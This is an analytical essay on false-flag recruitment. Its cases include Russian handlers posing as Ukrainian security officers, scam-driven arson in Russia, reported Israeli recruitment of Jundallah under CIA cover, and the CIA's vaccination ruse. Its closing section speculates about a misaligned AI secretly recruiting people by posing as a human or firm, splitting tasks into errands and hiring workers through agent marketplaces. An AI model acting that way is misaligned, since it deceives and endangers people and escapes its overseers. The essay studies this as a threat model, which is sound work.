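On 31 July 2026 a 69-year-old man from Kharkiv tried to kill Ihor Obolensky, who commanded the Khartiia Corps. The SSU says Russian handlers posing as its officers had told the man that Obolensky worked for the enemy. As proof they sent him an AI-generated picture of Obolensky in Moscow's Red Square, wearing a shirt with the letter Z, the symbol of Russia's invasion. A courier brought the gun. In its early account, the SSU mentions no smaller tasks before this one, so it may not have been a case of escalation.

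The shooting of the Ukrainian activist Serhii Sternenko is the clearest example of tasks growing over time, though it is less certain that a false flag was used. SSU (2025) describes the steps. Russian intelligence recruited a 45-year-old woman at the end of 2024, when she was looking for quick money online. She first photographed cars, and then her handlers told her to make a bomb and move to central Kyiv. In mid-April she started following Sternenko. She collected a pistol from a hiding place, and on 1 May 2025 she shot him in the leg.

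That account doesn't mention a false flag, but the woman told the court that her contact had claimed to be an SSU officer, according to Meduza's *I was intimidated, and then I fell in love* (2025) and Hunder, a Reuters reporter. She said she was afraid of him at first, then fell in love through his messages, though she never saw his photograph. Her lawyer said the contact had accused Sternenko of working for the FSB, and that she believed until the last moment that she was working for Ukraine, according to LB.ua (2025). The same article notes that the handler's messages, which the SSU published, were in illiterate Ukrainian. She needed dialysis, and her lawyer also spoke of a promised kidney transplant, according to Espreso's *Formal charges filed against suspect in Sternenko assassination attempt* (2025).

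She had an obvious reason to say she was deceived, and prosecutors accused her of acting for money. If all the accounts are partly true, money, fear, love, illness and patriotism all influenced her, and nobody can say how much the false flag added. Dovhaniuk reports in *A police officer collected information for the assassination attempt on Sternenko* that the SSU sent the case to court in April 2026. A trial may establish what she believed.

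Russia's impersonation of SSU officers is much like what the KGB did earlier in North Africa, though the SSU called it a new tactic in June 2025 and may not have seen it before. The KGB had the help of real local officers, but a handler can now do it with a telephone and a forged summons.

### Arson for a supposed FSB officer

The same thing happens in reverse in Russia, where the records are better. Mediazona's *The police are already looking for you. I'm a scammer* (2025) counted 187 attacks on recruitment offices, banks and other targets by people whom phone callers had deceived. There were six in 2022, 89 in 2023 and 92 in 2024. Of the 2024 attacks, 65 took place between 13 and 27 December. The Moscow Times' *Russian police arrest 44 amid wave of arson attacks* (2024) describes that wave and quotes the state news agency TASS as saying that many of those arrested were pensioners to whom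 scammers had offered payment.

Mediazona read 45 published verdicts, 24 of which contained detailed testimony. The caller usually pretended to be a bank employee, police officer or FSB officer and warned victims that thieves were after their savings. The victims moved their money to a "safe" account and then took out loans. Most broke off contact once the money was gone. The caller told those who stayed that the thieves were hiding in a recruitment office or a bank, and that a fire would help the security services catch them.

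A Russian security service has no obvious reason to burn down a Russian recruitment office, so the caller explains the request as part of a secret operation. The story is believable because police do sometimes stage events to trap criminals, and it can explain almost any order. In St Petersburg, a pensioner set a fire while shouting "Glory to Ukraine" and talking on the phone to someone she believed to be an FSB agent, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *St Petersburg pensioner jailed for 10 years* (2025). She had received hundreds of calls in the month before.

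Some defendants said even before the fire that they were helping the FSB, when they were not yet facing prison and the claim could not help them in court. A cleaner in Komsomolsk-on-Amur made petrol bombs in front of her son, and pushed him aside when he told her the callers were fraudsters and stood in her way. A clerk in Vladimir told her boss that she was working with the FSB and had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and did not believe him when he said she had been fooled. Judges in 26 of the 45 cases accepted that the callers had deceived the defendant, though in 11 verdicts they also found that she had conspired with them.

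These recruits would probably have refused if the callers had claimed to work for the other side. None of those convicted had a clear record of opposing the war, and character references described several as patriots who supported the president. Ekaterina Babaeva had one son fighting in Ukraine as an airborne officer. She filmed another son, then 17, throwing a petrol bomb at a recruitment office, and streamed the video to callers who had convinced them both that this was an FSB operation. A court sentenced her to 13 years and him to four and a half.

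It is unclear who directs the callers. Fraudulent call centres in Ukraine existed before the invasion and mostly pursue profit. Russian prosecutors say organisations connected with the Ukrainian government finance them, while Ukrainian officials publicly distance themselves from the calls. Either way, the recruits were wrong about whom they were serving, so these are false-flag recruitments in the broad sense, but an intelligence service may not be responsible for them.

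### What happened when people hesitated

Some of the Russian verdicts record the moment when a recruit resisted. When a sailor in Nakhodka had doubts about burning a recruitment office, the callers sent him a photograph of an order appointing him to a task "of state importance", supposedly part of a plan by the head of Russia's Investigative Committee, and he went ahead. Another caller invited a woman to look up his name and number on a search engine. The argument against false flags is right that recruits will ask for proof when the stakes rise, but they may accept weaker proof than it implies.

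Vladimir Vaitzel, from the Sverdlovsk region, found the story unconvincing and refused. The supposed FSB officer then said that his family would have trouble. During the March 2024 election, a caller told a woman in the Altai region to pour a mixture of petrol and green dye into a ballot box. When she tried to refuse, the caller said she would be an accomplice of the criminals if she didn't do it. Both gave in. Posing as a security service made this pressure possible, since recruiters posing as a bank or a Swiss engineering firm could not have made these threats and stayed in character.

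Others resisted. An 18-year-old student in Moscow refused to carry out an attack, his mother said, but he died by suicide the same day, while strangers were still calling and writing to him. In Ukraine, Shvets says someone forwards him a summons almost every day and asks whether it is real. People could protect themselves simply by calling or visiting the service whose name the caller used. Callers in Russia tried to prevent such checks by forbidding victims to talk to anyone, sometimes under a supposed secrecy agreement, and by staying in contact almost constantly. One verdict records 155 conversations in nine days with an 82-year-old woman in Perm.

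Nobody knows how many people refused altogether. If callers had proposed arson to 10,000 Russians, the 187 attacks would mean that fewer than 2 percent went through with it. Call centres can work with a refusal rate that high, but a KGB officer who had spent three years preparing one American secretary could not. The cases show that an official flag can bring some people to commit acts they would almost certainly have refused to commit for the true sponsor, but not that it works on most people.

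### Which requests the limit applies to

An official flag changes how the recruit sees the risk. Zhumagul Kurbanova, a 66-year-old woman in St Petersburg, was sentenced to ten years for setting fire to the entrance of a recruitment office. After the fire, she sent in her report and went home expecting thanks. She was surprised when two officers came to her door at two in the morning, and later told the court she hadn't realised they had come because of a crime. She thought the state had authorised the fire and she was safe, so she had not agreed to take a greater risk for her handler.

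The evidence doesn't separate the effect of the false flag from the effect of everything else the callers used. They had promised Kurbanova 50,000 roubles and threatened her with a debt of a million, and she had already lost borrowed money. Still, the threats, the appeal to duty and the apparent legality of the task all depended on the callers posing as officials. If they had offered her the same money on behalf of an oil company, they would have needed another explanation for the fire.

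The argument that false flags limit escalation therefore holds best when the recruit knows he is committing a crime and expects to need his employer afterwards. The Swiss bank's clerk will think hard before he steals files from a safe, because he knows the bank can't keep him out of prison. The argument is much weaker for a single act that the flag makes seem lawful, especially if the sponsor doesn't care whether the recruit gets caught. At least 132 of the 187 attacks in Mediazona's count led to criminal charges, which apparently did not trouble the callers. A woman in Tver realised after her fire that the man on the phone had tricked her. When she tried to shame him, he told her that he was a scammer and that the police were already looking for her. He could admit this because he had no further use for her.

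An official flag would be harder to maintain with the sources that intelligence services value most. An embassy clerk or a BND secretary works near real security officers and can ask them about a strange order. A recruit who reports for years also has many more chances to check than one who acts after nine days of calls. The FSB could send the veteran from Dnipropetrovsk an application form to join the SSU, but if he had kept working, he would eventually have expected a salary, a badge and an office to report to.

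## Harm to the party impersonated

Most drawbacks of a false flag fall on the sponsor, which can weigh them before it starts, such as spending years preparing a recruiter or going without documents it can't believably request. The operation also harms the party it impersonates, which didn't choose it and usually doesn't know about it. This is a form of *blowback*, harm from a secret operation that falls on its sponsor or on others. A sponsor that cares only about its own interests will ignore blowback on others unless the harm also reaches it.

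Suppose Danish officers pose as Swedes and recruit a Russian official. If Russia catches him and believes he was working for Sweden, it may retaliate against Sweden. Denmark is harmed only if the deception fails, for example if Sweden finds out and stops sharing intelligence with Denmark. If the deception becomes public, a real Swedish officer will also have trouble convincing the next Russian official that he is Swedish.

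Suppose, using invented numbers, that the operation is worth 10 points to Denmark and would do 30 points of damage to Sweden, which Denmark is impersonating. If there is a 20 percent chance that Sweden finds out and makes Denmark bear a loss equal to the full damage, Denmark expects to lose only 6 points. Since this is less than the 10 points it gains, Denmark goes ahead, although the operation does three times as much harm as good.

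Harm to the impersonated party matters less to the sponsor when the two are enemies. Russia loses nothing when Ukrainians stop trusting calls from their own security service, and may see that as a benefit. A sponsor has more reason to be careful with its friends, which is why the KGB was relieved that it had used the double agent "B" only against third countries.

### Israeli officers and Jundallah

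In January 2012, Mark Perry reported in the American magazine *Foreign Policy* that officers of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had used the name of Israel's closest ally by posing as CIA officers to recruit members of Jundallah. Jundallah was a militant group that killed Iranian officials and civilians. Its members were Sunni Muslims from the Baluch minority, who live on both sides of Iran's border with Pakistan.

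Perry's main evidence was a series of American intelligence memos from the last years of George W. Bush's presidency. Two serving intelligence officials, one of whom had read the memos, described them to him. They said the memos described an investigation that debunked reports from 2007 and 2008 that the CIA was secretly supporting Jundallah on White House orders. According to both officials, the United States had barred even the most incidental contact with the group, and it was the Israelis who had approached it, with American passports and plenty of dollars. CIA field reports placed some of the meetings in London. One official called the recruiting "nearly in the open".

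Posing as Americans would have made sense for Israeli recruiters, because a Sunni militant who wanted to fight Iran might take money from the United States but would probably refuse it from Israel.

The officials said the news went up through the head of CIA operations to the White House, where Bush "went absolutely ballistic". His staff worried that Israel was putting Americans at risk, since anyone who blamed Washington for Jundallah's killings might attack American personnel in return, though the officials didn't describe an actual reprisal. The operation also threatened American relations with Pakistan, which Iran was pressing to crack down on the group.

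Israel seems to have suffered few consequences for it. The emptywheel blog post *Foreign Policy's "False Flag"* quotes a passage in which a senior administration official vowed to "take the gloves off" with Israel. An intelligence officer told Perry that the United States then did nothing, because of "political and bureaucratic inertia". Some of Bush's advisers asked whose side the Israelis were on, while others argued that an enemy's enemy was a friend. JMCC, a Palestinian media centre, summarised Perry as saying that Barack Obama later cut back joint programmes with Israel. emptywheel doubted that the cut went very deep, since the Stuxnet computer worm had attacked Iranian infrastructure. If Perry's sources were right about Bush's response, the Danish calculation was too pessimistic in Israel's case, because the Americans found out and were furious but did not punish it.

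### The denial and the critics

Oren (2012), in the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz*, quoted a senior Israeli official who called the report "absolute nonsense". The official argued that if the story were true, Meir Dagan, who ran Mossad at the time, could never have set foot in Washington again. *The False Flag Waves in the Fog*, by emptywheel, discusses this argument.

This argument is weak, because Perry's own sources said the Americans had let the matter drop. emptywheel added that under Dagan, Mossad had embarrassingly used allied countries' passports for a killing in Dubai. The Dubai killing and Duane Clarridge's claim that Israelis had often posed as CIA officers to recruit Arabs make the Jundallah story more plausible, but they don't prove any of it.

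Perry's sourcing is the larger problem. His six sources, including four retired officers who confirmed the operation, were all anonymous and all from the American side. It suited the CIA for people to believe that Israel had dealt with Jundallah and the agency had not. The article also appeared two days after a bomb killed an Iranian nuclear scientist in Tehran, when the US government was anxious to show that it had no part in such killings. Chris Toensing, writing for MERIP, a research group on the Middle East, noted a good deal of hostility to the Israelis in the Pentagon and the CIA. He also thought the officers' disapproval of political killings was pious posturing, given American drone strikes.

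Others criticised the article itself. According to emptywheel, its language was ambiguous and could mean either that American officers watched the London meetings helplessly or that they had agreed to them. A listener complained to the American radio station WBUR that Perry was biased against Israel. In his reply, published in WBUR's *Listener Feedback* (2012), Perry confirmed that he had been an unpaid adviser to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, and said he had also been a friend of the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin. He insisted that Mossad had denied nothing, but Israel's policy is neither to confirm nor to deny such operations, so its silence is not evidence for either side.

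The recruits may not have believed they were working for Americans. emptywheel suggested that hiding behind Americans let Israel's Iranian partners pretend they weren't working with the "Zionist enemy". If they knew they were working for Israel, this was an ordinary recruitment in which both sides kept up a pretense. The pretense still protected the recruits, and emptywheel pointed out that Perry's article took this protection away. Americans would have faced the same danger whether or not the recruits were deceived, because the danger depended on what Iran believed.

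### The Americans' own contacts

Two years later, Risen and Apuzzo (2014) reported in the New York Times article *Getting Close to Terror, but Not to Stop It* that the United States had dealt with Jundallah after all. They identified the contact as Thomas McHale, a Port Authority of New York and New Jersey detective who served on an FBI counterterrorism task force. Through an informant in the New York area, McHale developed sources inside Jundallah's leadership, and the FBI and CIA jointly supervised those sources.

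In 2007 a Jundallah car bomb killed 11 members of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A CIA officer then noticed a warning in one of McHale's earlier reports that something big was about to happen. The agency's lawyers thought such advance knowledge could look like tacit support for terrorism, and the CIA ended its part in the arrangement. The FBI and later the Pentagon carried on, even after the State Department listed Jundallah as a terrorist organisation in 2010. Officials told the reporters that the United States had never directed or approved an attack.

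This is hard to reconcile with a ban on even incidental contact. The ban may have applied only to the CIA once its lawyers had objected, or Perry's sources may not have known about McHale. But in 2008 senior FBI officials approved a trip on which McHale met his informants in Afghanistan, and CIA rules required that agency's approval too. The CIA's Iran division gave McHale an award the next year.

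Risen and Apuzzo don't mention Israeli recruiters, so their report neither confirms nor refutes Perry's story, but it does make the harm harder to attribute. Iran repeatedly accused the United States of working with Jundallah, and American officials denied it. If Iran had retaliated, nobody could have said how much of the blame belonged to Israelis posing as Americans and how much to actual Americans. The contacts may even have made the false flag easier to believe, since a militant who had heard that some of his leaders were talking to Americans had less reason to doubt a recruiter who claimed to be American.

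### The vaccination ruse in Pakistan

Economists have measured the harm done by a CIA operation that misused a trusted role. The operation shows how such a deception, once public, can harm the people who really hold that role, although it was not a pure false-flag recruitment.

In early 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It wanted DNA from the children there to compare with a sample from his late sister, so it recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a vaccination campaign. He hired junior health workers who did not know the CIA was involved. They began giving hepatitis B vaccine in a poor part of the city in March, then moved to the suburb where the compound stood. A nurse reportedly got inside, but it is unclear whether anyone obtained DNA. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and The Guardian revealed the ruse on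 11 July.

The health workers really were vaccinating children, as they believed, and nobody had asked them to do anything secret, but they were wrong about whom their work served. The campaign deceived them, the families and Pakistan's health authorities, who had not agreed to it.

The Pakistani Taliban had long preached that vaccination was a Western plot to sterilise Muslims. They could now also cite the real case of a doctor who worked for the CIA, and they issued religious edicts warning that vaccinators might be spies. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) tests whether parents stopped vaccinating their children as a result.

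Vaccination rates change for many reasons, so a simple comparison of before and after would show little. The economists instead used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares two changes:

estimated effect = change where Islamist parties were popular − change where they were not

The economists expected parents in districts with many Islamist voters to hear more of the Taliban's message and to believe it more readily. They measured Islamist support with the 2008 election results. Their data on children came from a national household survey covering 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012, and they counted a child as vaccinated only if the interviewer saw the vaccination recorded on a card. Most children who get a first polio dose get it within three months of birth, so for polio they compared children born after the news with those born more than three months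 before it.

Vaccination fell further in districts where Islamist parties were stronger. For each standard deviation (a measure of how widely districts differ) of extra support, the share of children with a first polio dose fell by an extra 5.8 percentage points. The extra fall was 5.4 points for both the measles vaccine and the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. These are declines of 12 to 20 percent from the average rates. The gap between a district near the top of the range for Islamist support and one near the bottom was 23 to 39 percent.

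Several checks suggest that parents' beliefs caused the fall in vaccination. Before the news, rates in the two sorts of district had not been diverging. Afterwards, the number of vaccination drives changed similarly in both, so parents seem to have been refusing vaccines that were still on offer. Rates for polio and the combined vaccine fell about three points more for girls than for boys, as one would expect if parents believed the sterilisation rumour, which was often about girls in particular. Parents in districts with more Islamist support also became less likely to take a sick child to a trained doctor.

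The estimates can't show how many children in Pakistan went unvaccinated because of the CIA. Suppose (with invented figures) that the vaccination rate fell from 50 to 47 percent where Islamist parties were weak and from 50 to 40 percent where they were strong. The estimated effect would be the seven-point difference between the two declines, which excludes the three points that both places lost, even if the ruse caused those too. The survey also left out the tribal areas on the Afghan border, where the Taliban's boycotts and many of their attacks on vaccinators took place.

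The estimates also don't separate the effect of the ruse from the effect of the Taliban's use of it. The declines in vaccination were larger where more people distrusted or ignored the mainstream media, which had covered the ruse fully but supported vaccines. This suggests that most of the damage came through the Taliban's retelling of the news. An exposed impersonation may therefore do less harm when nobody has a motive to keep talking about it.

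The effect on disease is less certain. One standard deviation more Islamist support was associated with about 0.8 more polio cases per district, nearly double the average, but the economists had only four years of annual counts and had to treat all of 2011 as coming after a story that broke in July. The fall in vaccination was smaller among children born after mid-2012, possibly because vaccinators had by then begun to bring in religious leaders who endorsed the vaccines, though the study doesn't establish the cause.

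### What the United States promised

In January 2013 the deans of twelve American schools of public health wrote to Obama to protest against the ruse, which they compared to the CIA's early infiltration of the Peace Corps, according to WGBH's *CIA Says It Will No Longer Use Vaccine Programs As Cover* (2014). They said both practices had to stop so that volunteers would be safe and could reach the people most at risk of disease.

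The White House replied in May 2014 that the CIA's director, John Brennan, had decided the previous August that the agency would make "no operational use" of vaccination programmes or their workers. The agency would also not seek or use genetic material from the programmes. The policy applied worldwide, to both Americans and foreigners. CIA's *[AIN] RE* (2014) contains the emails in which officials gave this wording to a reporter. In them, a spokesperson says the agency was publicising the policy to take away an excuse that militants had used for attacking vaccinators. The policy could hardly have reassured anyone during the nine months before it was made public.

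The spokesperson added that militants in Pakistan had been attacking aid workers for years before the ruse. That is a fair answer to anyone who blames the CIA for every such attack, but it doesn't explain why vaccination rates fell where and when they did. iNFOnews' *After polio outbreaks, CIA promises never again to use vaccination programs* reported that neither the White House letter nor the CIA's statement admitted a mistake. The undertaking binds only one agency, a later director could withdraw it, and its wording doesn't mention other kinds of medical work.

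### Invented flags and borrowed professions

A sponsor might try to avoid these harms by inventing the group its recruiters claim to represent. Drozdov's circle of old Wehrmacht officers didn't exist, so it had no embassy for an angry government to attack, and impersonating it couldn't offend an ally.

A recruiter who invents an organisation still exploits the trust people have in real organisations of the same kind. The harm depends less on whether the name is real than on how much those organisations rely on trust. Afridi ran his own campaign outside the official programme, yet the damage fell on official vaccinators. If a recruiter invents a medical charity, people who learn of it will suspect real medical charities. If he invents an engineering firm, the suspicion is spread over thousands of companies, few of which need strangers to let them into their homes.

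Rules on the professions that intelligence officers impersonate mostly protect real members from recruitment. In 1976 the CIA announced that it would not pay accredited American journalists and would have no secret paid relationship with American clergy or missionaries. Vincent Cannistraro, a former CIA officer, also recalled rules against using journalists as sources, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Memo suggests FBI had mole inside ABC News 1990s* (2011). An officer who poses as a reporter for an invented newspaper has not used a real journalist, but he may put the next real reporter to arrive in just as much danger as if he had.

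The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids fighters to kill, injure or capture an enemy by pretending to be civilians. A soldier therefore may not pose as an aid worker to get close enough to shoot an enemy. The ban doesn't cover posing as an aid worker to recruit someone.

### Whom a false flag wrongs

In her book on the ethics of espionage, the Oxford philosopher Cécile Fabre (2022) argues that spying is justified only when it protects people's fundamental rights from wrongful threats. Within that limit she allows a good deal of deception. In one example, an agent befriends guerrilla fighters under a false identity and learns of a possible attack. She thinks he doesn't wrong them, because by threatening other people's rights they have forfeited their right not to be deceived.

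According to a review in the journal Mind, *Spying Through a Glass Darkly* argues that a service may still deceive someone who has forfeited nothing if he has a duty to bear that burden to help others, or if the good at stake is significantly greater. On this view, the members of Jundallah who took part in killing civilians would have little complaint about Israeli officers lying to them. L, the American secretary who wanted to stop depending on her relatives, would have a much stronger one.

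Fabre also thinks that anyone who holds secrets that could stop serious violations of rights has a duty to hand them over, even if this is treason. A service may blackmail a person into doing this duty, and by the same reasoning it could perhaps trick him into doing it. But a false flag prevents the recruit from judging for himself whether his treason is justified. Hofer thought she was deciding whether to help some old soldiers found a conservative movement, so she had no chance to decide whether Moscow should see NATO's plans.

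Fabre is stricter about sex. She argues that a target who sleeps with an agent lying about his identity hasn't given valid consent, so this is rape and no intelligence aim can excuse it. That would rule out recruitment by "Romeos" under any flag. The Mind reviewer agrees about such cases but finds others less clear, such as when the service arranges the encounter without the lover's knowledge.

The impersonated party has usually forfeited no rights either, and it never meets the recruiter. Fabre (2023), in *Reply to Critics*, considers a related problem from war. The philosopher Rhiannon Neilsen had proposed that a state could hack an enemy's computers and issue false orders in the names of enemy officers to delay a massacre. She would rule out impersonating the head of state, so that his soldiers would still believe him if he ordered an end to the killing.

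Fabre objects that the exemption wouldn't work. A ceasefire order has to pass through junior officers, and troops who know the enemy has impersonated those officers have no reason to obey. Hardliners could also claim that a genuine order was fake. She would let the hackers falsify information about munitions or the location of victims, but not impersonate officials or forge their orders.

Her objection applies only partly to recruitment. A recruiter who pretends to be a CIA officer in a London hotel isn't forging an order to an army, and if the pretence is never discovered, it doesn't make people distrust real CIA officers. The objection applies more strongly to callers who pose as Ukrainian or Russian security officers, because they do it so often that a citizen has good reason to hang up on a real one. Dudai similarly argues in *Tinker, Tailor, Soldier, Informer* that when security forces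 recruit large numbers of informants in civil conflicts, neighbours stop trusting one another and people become less willing to volunteer information that could save lives. Fabre accepts that mass recruitment can't be justified when it does this much harm.

A sponsor applying her test would have to count all harm to the impersonated party, whether or not it expected to suffer any consequences itself. In the Danish example, an operation that gains 10 points but does Sweden 30 points of harm would fail. For the Jundallah operation, the Israelis would have had to count the Americans who might die in a reprisal, along with the Iranian civilians the group was already killing.

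## Whether a hidden AI sponsor would face the same limits

An artificial intelligence (AI) system could in principle be a sponsor too. Suppose a *misaligned* AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users never intended, recruited people to act for it while posing as a human or an organisation. Would the limits that spies have faced also restrict what it could ask its recruits to do?

There is no known case of an AI acting as the hidden sponsor. This scenario differs from a state or a criminal gang using AI as a tool. If Russian officers had used a chatbot to write to the veteran who nearly shot Filimonov, Russia would still have been the sponsor, and the chatbot would have done part of the handler's job. Nearly all the available evidence concerns such tools or comes from experiments. It can show how well software might do a handler's work, but not what goals a misaligned system would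 pursue or what risks it would take.

An AI sponsor could sometimes admit to being an AI and still mislead people about whom they were serving. An AI agent is a system that can carry out tasks, such as sending messages and making payments, with little supervision. It might tell a courier truthfully that it is software and falsely that it is acting for a logistics company. If the delivery looked ordinary, the courier wouldn't have agreed to secret work, so he wouldn't be a recruit in the strict sense. He would be more like the vaccinators in Abbottabad, who did an ordinary job without knowing that the CIA had arranged it.

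### Cheaper conversations

Labour is the limit that AI seems most likely to weaken. The KGB needed two to three years to find and train one recruiter agent, and Safo spent months pretending to lose faith in the BND. Software can keep up many pretences at once without fatigue.

In *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy organisation, made the case to American intelligence agencies that an AI system could hold hundreds of early conversations with possible sources at the same time, remember every detail and keep its cover story consistent for months. SCSP reached this conclusion after holding workshops with intelligence experts, lawyers and people from the AI industry.

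SCSP reports no trial of such a system. Much of its description assumes that technology is the only constraint, and a language model wrote the fictional scenario that opens the paper. SCSP is also inconsistent about trust. It claims that an algorithm can't build the trust needed to make someone betray his country, but elsewhere it expects people to see the AI as an unusually understanding friend.

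In SCSP's plan, a human officer would approve every recruitment and every risky task. The work would therefore still require some human labour, and the number of recruits would depend on how many cases the officers could review. This limit applies only when people use AI as a tool, because a misaligned AI would not wait for approval.

Cunliffe (2023), in *Cyber-enabled tradecraft and contemporary espionage*, is more sceptical about remote recruitment. He argues that a "tradecraft paradox" will usually stop Western services from using the internet to recruit senior officials living in Russia and China. The riskier a step is, the more confident an officer must be that the candidate is not a plant. But where surveillance makes meetings too dangerous, the officer has few safe ways to gain that confidence. The officer could skip the preparation and pitch to a near stranger, but the KGB officer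 Victor Cherkashin thought such pitches put great pressure on the target and often failed.

In one of Cunliffe's cases, a Russian operative tried to pressure an American diplomat by email. The diplomat reported it, and American security officials replied in his name and arranged a meeting with the Russian. An AI sponsor could be deceived in the same way, because writing well wouldn't help it tell who is replying.

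The two analyses conflict less than they seem to. Cunliffe accepts that the internet helps espionage in most places, and mentions a 2017 German accusation that China had targeted more than 10,000 Germans through networks such as LinkedIn. SCSP wants human officers to handle the most valuable sources. Cunliffe wrote before today's AI systems existed, but his argument depends on surveillance and missing information, which a more fluent recruiter would not remove.

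How much cheap conversation helps depends on how many people could do the job:

expected recruits = people the sponsor can reach × share who agree

Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 10,000 agrees to be recruited. A system that contacts a million people gets 100 recruits. If it needs a cipher clerk at an embassy that has three, it can expect 0.0003 recruits, and holding hundreds of conversations at once doesn't help. AI saves the most labour when almost anyone will do, but when the sponsor needs rare access, it still has to persuade one of the few people who have it.

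Contacting a million people also creates a risk of detection that a patient human recruiter avoids. If one in 100 reports the approach, the authorities receive 10,000 reports. They can learn what the messages look like and warn everyone else before most of the 100 recruits have done anything.

### What the persuasion experiments measured

AI systems now persuade people better than human experts do, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and rated it again.

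In the first two experiments, AI moved opinions about 14 points further than a neutral chat did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them about 8 points further. None of the 275 laypeople and debaters in those experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it gave. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to a debater's speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had practised against it. No person can type 300 words in under a second, so an AI posing as human might have to give up this advantage.

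The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision to give.

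A recruiter who hides his purpose would care more about slow, covert influence. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this kind of influence on 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

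This counts against the fear that an AI could gradually change someone's outlook without them noticing. But the chatbot argued only when the topic came up, so some participants may have heard very few arguments. It also hid that it was trying to persuade, whereas a false flag hides who the sponsor is. A recruiter eventually has to ask for something, and in that respect his pitch is more like the open conversation than the covert one.

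### Why opinions and donations are weak proxies

Changing what people think doesn't reliably change what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI systems ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions and support the organisations behind them. In the second of two studies, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 versions in the first study, the correlation between the two effects was close to zero (0.05).

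The AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't support the petition at first, but it got people to act mainly when they already supported it. A false flag also relies on a cause the candidate already likes, so the petition result is more relevant to false-flag recruitment than the opinion studies are. However, signing a petition is a much smaller commitment than spying.

Giving 21 pence to a children's charity is legal, takes a few seconds and never has to be repeated, and the donor can tell his family about it. A recruit may have to break the law, lie to the people he lives with and keep going for years. The researchers also paid people to take part in the experiments, so the AI didn't have to win their attention.

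False-flag recruitment also uses a different kind of influence from policy argument. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. A false-flag recruit can inspect his reasons too, but the most important one, his employer's identity, is false. An AI's skill at arguing about tax policy is therefore weak evidence of how well it could maintain that lie.

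These differences suggest that the experiments overstate what AI could get people to do in secret. The experiments might also understate it in one respect, because they measure average effects on thousands of participants. A sponsor with enough candidates needs only the most susceptible person in 10,000, and an average doesn't show what that person would do.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the experimental results haven't carried over to politics. In one campaign during the 2026 American midterm elections, AI chatbots texted voters, but only 1.7 percent replied. Of those who replied, 10 to 20 percent stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At those rates, texting 100,000 voters would produce 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. This is a poor result for an election campaign, but it could be plenty for a recruiter.

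Human callers persuaded people to carry out most or all of the 187 attacks that Mediazona counted in Russia. An AI no more persuasive than those callers would be dangerous if it could do the same work more cheaply.

### Requests would still have to fit the flag

The limit on believable requests is the most likely to apply to a hidden AI sponsor, because it depends on what the recruit believes. A clerk who thinks he works for a Swiss bank will find a question about weapons licences equally odd whether it secretly comes from a foreign army or an AI.

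An AI could pose as a wider range of sponsors. The KGB needed a real French executive to represent a French company, whereas software could claim to be from anywhere, provided it never had to appear in person. But the executive had a desk and a company switchboard to support his story, and an AI with no such backing may be exposed if the recruit phones the company.

A more serious doubt is that an AI's requests might be easier to disguise. An army's intelligence service needs secrets that no bank would ask about, but a misaligned AI might mainly want money, computing equipment or somebody to sign a contract, as plenty of ordinary businesses do. If so, most of its requests would be believable and the limit would rarely constrain it. The limit would still matter if the AI wanted something that few legitimate organisations would ask a stranger for, such as entry to a guarded laboratory.

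The experiments offer some indirect evidence about how well people notice deception in a chat. In the study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt their partner had lied. But the participants had nothing to lose by believing a wrong figure about public spending. A person who could go to prison has more reason to check what they are told, although the Russian arson cases show that some people still don't check.

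A recruit can become suspicious only if he has another explanation in mind. Publicity about AI deception could therefore narrow the range of requests he would believe, even if nobody identified a false message. In the bank example, a clerk who is only slightly less sure of his employer at the start loses far more confidence after one odd request. Requests from honest businesses that hire people remotely would also meet more suspicion.

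### Many small jobs instead of one large one

A sponsor that can't ask one person to do a large task might split it into small, ordinary pieces and ask many people to do one each. Each person would see only a harmless errand, so the strangeness and danger of the whole task wouldn't deter them.

AI agents can already hire people for errands. RentAHuman, a marketplace built for this purpose, opened in February 2026 and reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026). The paper compares it to services that pay people to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block software. Attackers who needed someone to carry out a physical part of an attack used to search slowly through criminal forums or personal networks, and the paper argues that marketplaces like RentAHuman make finding someone much easier.

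Registration figures exaggerate how much work AIs hire people to do. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but having a profile doesn't mean someone has completed a job. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, described the platform's success in October as symbolic so far. His article shows a worker in Budapest holding a sign that reads "An AI hired me for this job".

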